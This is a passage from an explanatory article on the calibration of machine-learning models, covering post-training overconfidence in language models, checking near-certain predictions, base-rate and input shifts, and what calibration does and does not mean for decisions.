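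The average gains came mostly from weaker models. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, and generally harmed CatBoost. Platt scaling lowered the log loss in only half of all cases. Part of the harm may come from having less training data, since some data must be set aside for recalibration, as Manokhin and Grønhaug point out. For an already well-calibrated model, the harm from losing that data may outweigh the benefit of recalibration.

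### Language models before and after post-training

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. Post-training then uses example conversations, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after the second stage. They used MMLU questions and read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model:

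| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

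Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in every model. Most of the worsening came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little more. The paper describes these ECEs as covering all four answers to each question, but their size suggests that they cover only the top answer, as ECE usually does. A model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 on the top answer and 0.21 over all four. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B therefore seems to have been nearly certain of almost every answer.

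Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration on free-text answers. They asked a model the same question 50 times, grouped the responses by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated.

They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of its most probable answer in all such cases would reduce the loss, and if that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. This argument assumes only that no easy improvement remains, which is a much weaker assumption than is needed to show that the model matches the true posterior. Consistent with the argument, calibration hardly depended on model size,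 and base models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. A trivia question has a nearly certain answer, so the true posterior for that answer is close to 1. A small model that can answer few of the questions is far from that posterior and makes far fewer extreme predictions, but it is still calibrated.

The argument fails if a model can't predict its answer in advance. When base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses, so the models looked underconfident. The argument also doesn't apply to training on preferences or rewards, because the objective isn't a proper scoring rule. In one family of models, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations was much better calibrated than one trained further on preferences.

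Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, followed the Olmo2 model through its post-training and found that every stage harmed calibration, including the first of these steps. The studies may disagree because they measure confidence differently. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which does not give the probability of the whole answer. If two tokens have probabilities of 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.75, but the model would produce that answer only half the time. Another possible reason is that cross-entropy favours calibration only on data like the training data, and the example conversations may not resemble the test questions.

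Tan and colleagues also scored an assistant's answers with the probabilities of the base model it came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On SQuAD, the ECE fell from 0.526 to 0.296, so the probabilities were still not well calibrated there.

These results come from models with published weights, most of them fairly small. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the developers' reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, which also showed that post-training made calibration worse.

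### Checking predictions near certainty

Extreme predicted probabilities are especially hard to check, which makes it hard to tell whether a model makes too few or too many of them. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an e of about 3/n. After 3,000 extreme predictions without an error, we can say with 95% confidence only that their error rate is below about 0.1%. If one prediction in five is extreme, getting 3,000 of them takes about 15,000 labelled cases.

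A few errors give only a rough estimate of a model's true error rate. Three errors in 3,000 predictions match a claimed error rate of 0.1% exactly, but they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.02% to 0.29%. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% takes roughly 12,000 predictions. Mistakes in the labels also matter more when error rates are this low. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 99.9% of the time will appear to be wrong in 0.6% of cases.

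Such errors barely raise the ECE. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to each of 10,000 answers and is right 99% of the time. Its probabilities imply 10 errors, but it makes 100, and its ECE is only 0.009. If these answers are a fifth of the test set and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ECE is 0.0018, far below the values for the image networks above. The error is easy to see on the log-odds scale, where the prediction is 6.9 and should be 4.6.

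The error can be expensive. Suppose a person can check an answer for $1 and an undetected mistake costs $500. Based on the model's probabilities, an unchecked answer costs $0.50 on average, so checking would seem not to be worthwhile, but the real average is $5. Leaving all 10,000 answers unchecked would cost $50,000, compared with $10,000 for checking them all.

Binning can hide miscalibration completely. With 15 equal-width bins, the last bin holds every prediction above about 0.933. Suppose half the predictions in that bin are 0.999 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half are 0.95 and are right 95.9% of the time. The mean prediction and the mean frequency are both 0.9745, so the gap is zero. It is more informative to count the errors among predictions above 0.99 and above 0.999 separately, and compare each count with the number the predictions imply.

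Very small probabilities cause the same difficulty in systems that act many times. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that frontier models can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities, and note that standard calibration measures will not detect this. A test of 3,000 decisions would probably not include an action with a probability of one in 100,000.

### When class frequencies change

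Even a model that matches the true posterior exactly becomes miscalibrated if the classes become more or less common. Suppose a hospital trains a model in a clinic where half of the patients have a disease and then uses it to screen a population in which only 1% do. If sick people still produce the same measurements as before, and healthy people do too, the likelihoods in Bayes' rule stay the same and only the prior changes:

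new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so each prediction's odds should be divided by 99:

| Correct probability in the clinic | Correct probability in screening |
| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A patient for whom the model gives a 99% probability now has an even chance of being healthy. The model still ranks patients correctly, and subtracting log 99 (about 4.6) from every patient's log-odds restores the posterior. Platt scaling can make this correction, but temperature scaling can't because it has no intercept.

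The change in base rate also affects how many predictions should be extreme. In the normal example with centres at 0 and 3, the true posterior is extreme for 49% of inputs when the classes are equally common. When class 2 makes up only 1% of cases, that share rises to about 92%, with nearly all of the extreme posteriors close to 0. The old model would still make extreme predictions for only 49% of inputs. A changed base rate can therefore cause a shortage of extreme predictions without any smoothing or loss of information.

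### When the inputs change

If the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same true posterior, a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when its predictions don't match that posterior. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 in two equally common regions with true rates of 60% and 80%. A reliability diagram doesn't show this grouping loss, because the two rates average to 70%. If the first region then supplies 90% of the cases, the outcome frequency falls to 62% while the model still predicts 0.7. A model that matches the posterior stays calibrated after such a change, because each of its predictions is correct for its own input.

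On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, Hekler and colleagues found that the older models' ECEs rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer models' fell by 0.022 to 0.037. This fall does not necessarily mean that the newer models had become better at judging unfamiliar photographs. Minderer and colleagues had warned that an underconfident model can appear to improve under a shift, because the shift lowers its accuracy more than its confidence and so offsets the underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this offset. For EVA, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs raised the ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

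Label smoothing has a similar effect. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets with different amounts of it, and the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of corruption. Smoothing had changed the networks' overall confidence without making them better at adapting it to each image.

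Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic shifts, such as a different scanner, hospital population or tissue stain. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, before and after the shift. Adding a few unrelated texture images to the recalibration data improved the calibration of single models under a shift. However, methods that improved calibration under a shift often made it worse on unshifted data, as one would expect if they mainly lower confidence everywhere.

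For ensembles, recalibrating each network before averaging worked better under distribution shift than recalibrating the average. A likely reason is that an average of calibrated predictions is usually underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence that the shift causes.

### From known posteriors to a model in use

A result on known-posterior data carries over to a deployed model only if the model makes the same kind of mistake. Fitting a temperature on held-out labels can partly test this. If the best temperature is below one, the model is underconfident, as ConvNeXt was, and the smoothing experiments are the relevant ones. If it is above one, the model is overconfident, and the overfitting experiments are a better guide. A best temperature of one doesn't rule out grouping loss.

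The labels in the two tasks also need to be about equally noisy. The lowest possible error on the generated animal faces was 0.2%, so a network that memorized its training labels would have learned almost nothing false. In the experiment that assigned disease risks to photographs, most outcomes were partly random, and memorizing them ruined the predictions. Predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month is probably closer to the second task, so a network that does well on the animal faces could be badly overconfident about readmissions.

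The amount of training data has to be comparable too. In the theory of linear classifiers, overconfidence depends largely on the number of training cases per parameter. This ratio is a poor guide for deep networks, since the networks trained on the two rings came close to the posterior with far more parameters than training cases. The gap between the loss on training cases and the loss on new ones may be a better basis for comparison, because it shows how much the model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. This gap tends to be small for base language models, which are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, whereas a network trained on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can fit every label.

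Finally, for the reasons above, neither the inputs nor the class frequencies can have shifted. These conditions are rarely all met exactly, so the direction of an error is more likely to carry over than its size. If strong smoothing makes a network underconfident on generated data, it will probably make a similar network underconfident on real data. But a KL divergence of 0.026 on generated cats and dogs is almost no help in estimating the KL divergence on mammograms.

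### Does the mismatch matter for decisions?

ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains how calibration helps with decisions. When a decision depends only on the model's prediction, its average result depends on how often the outcome occurs among cases given that prediction. For a calibrated model, this frequency equals the prediction. Someone who treats the prediction as the true posterior therefore gets the best average result possible from the prediction alone, and can forecast that result without collecting labels.

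Suppose a bank earns $10 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $90 on one that the customer doesn't. Lending is worthwhile if the probability of default is below 10%. A calibrated model gives each of 1,000 applicants an 8% probability of default, so the bank lends to all of them and correctly expects an average profit of $2 per loan, or $2,000 in total.

A better prediction would have allowed better decisions. Suppose half of the applicants have a true default probability of 1% and the other half 15%. If the bank lends to everyone, it earns $4,500 on the first group and loses $2,500 on the second, for a profit of $2,000. With the true posterior, it would lend only to the first group and more than double its profit. The calibrated model correctly forecasts the profit from lending to everyone but doesn't show that a larger one was possible.

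The lost information matters here because the two true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. If they had been 7% and 9%, the bank would have lent to everyone with or without it. Even a calibrated model with the highest possible accuracy can lose a user money in this way, because accuracy is measured at a threshold of one half, and a different threshold may be better given the user's costs.

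Calibration isn't strictly necessary for good decisions either. In an example from the ICLR Blogposts article, an image classifier gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, but only 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are right. Its confidence is too high in both groups, yet discarding the second group raises the accuracy from 50% to 80%. The user of an overconfident model does need labelled cases to find the right threshold, and it is hardest to collect enough of them for predictions near certainty.

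Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of image models on a similar task, in which a user can reject a prediction for a fixed penalty. One ResNet had an error rate 0.08 lower than another's but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of the predictions. But the difference in ECE was small, so the result doesn't show that accuracy would outweigh an ECE of 0.2 or 0.4.

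For badly overconfident language models, recalibration prevents harm but may not make the model useful. *BAS* (2026) scores how well a model's stated confidence supports decisions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, recalibration typically lowered the ECE from 0.6–0.9 to a few hundredths. The decision score rose from −2.97 to 0.02 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −3.86 to 0.001 for GPT-4o mini. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence no longer encouraged harmful reliance on wrong answers, but it had almost no positive value for decisions.

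The lost information can matter most for small groups. The ICLR Blogposts article quotes an example of a dark-skinned patient who has a 40% risk of cancer but whom a model classifies as healthy with 98% confidence. Such a model can still be calibrated, even though it underestimates the risk for these patients by a factor of 20. If they are 1% of everyone with a predicted risk of 2%, and the other 99% have an average risk of 1.6%, the overall frequency is about 2%, as predicted.

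Checking calibration separately for each group can reveal such an error if someone has recorded the group. Among 10,000 patients with a predicted risk of 2%, 100 would belong to the smaller group, and about 40 of those would have cancer instead of the expected 2, a difference far too large to be chance. If nobody has recorded the group or thought to check it, the 10,000 patients appear in the reliability diagram as a single point on the diagonal.
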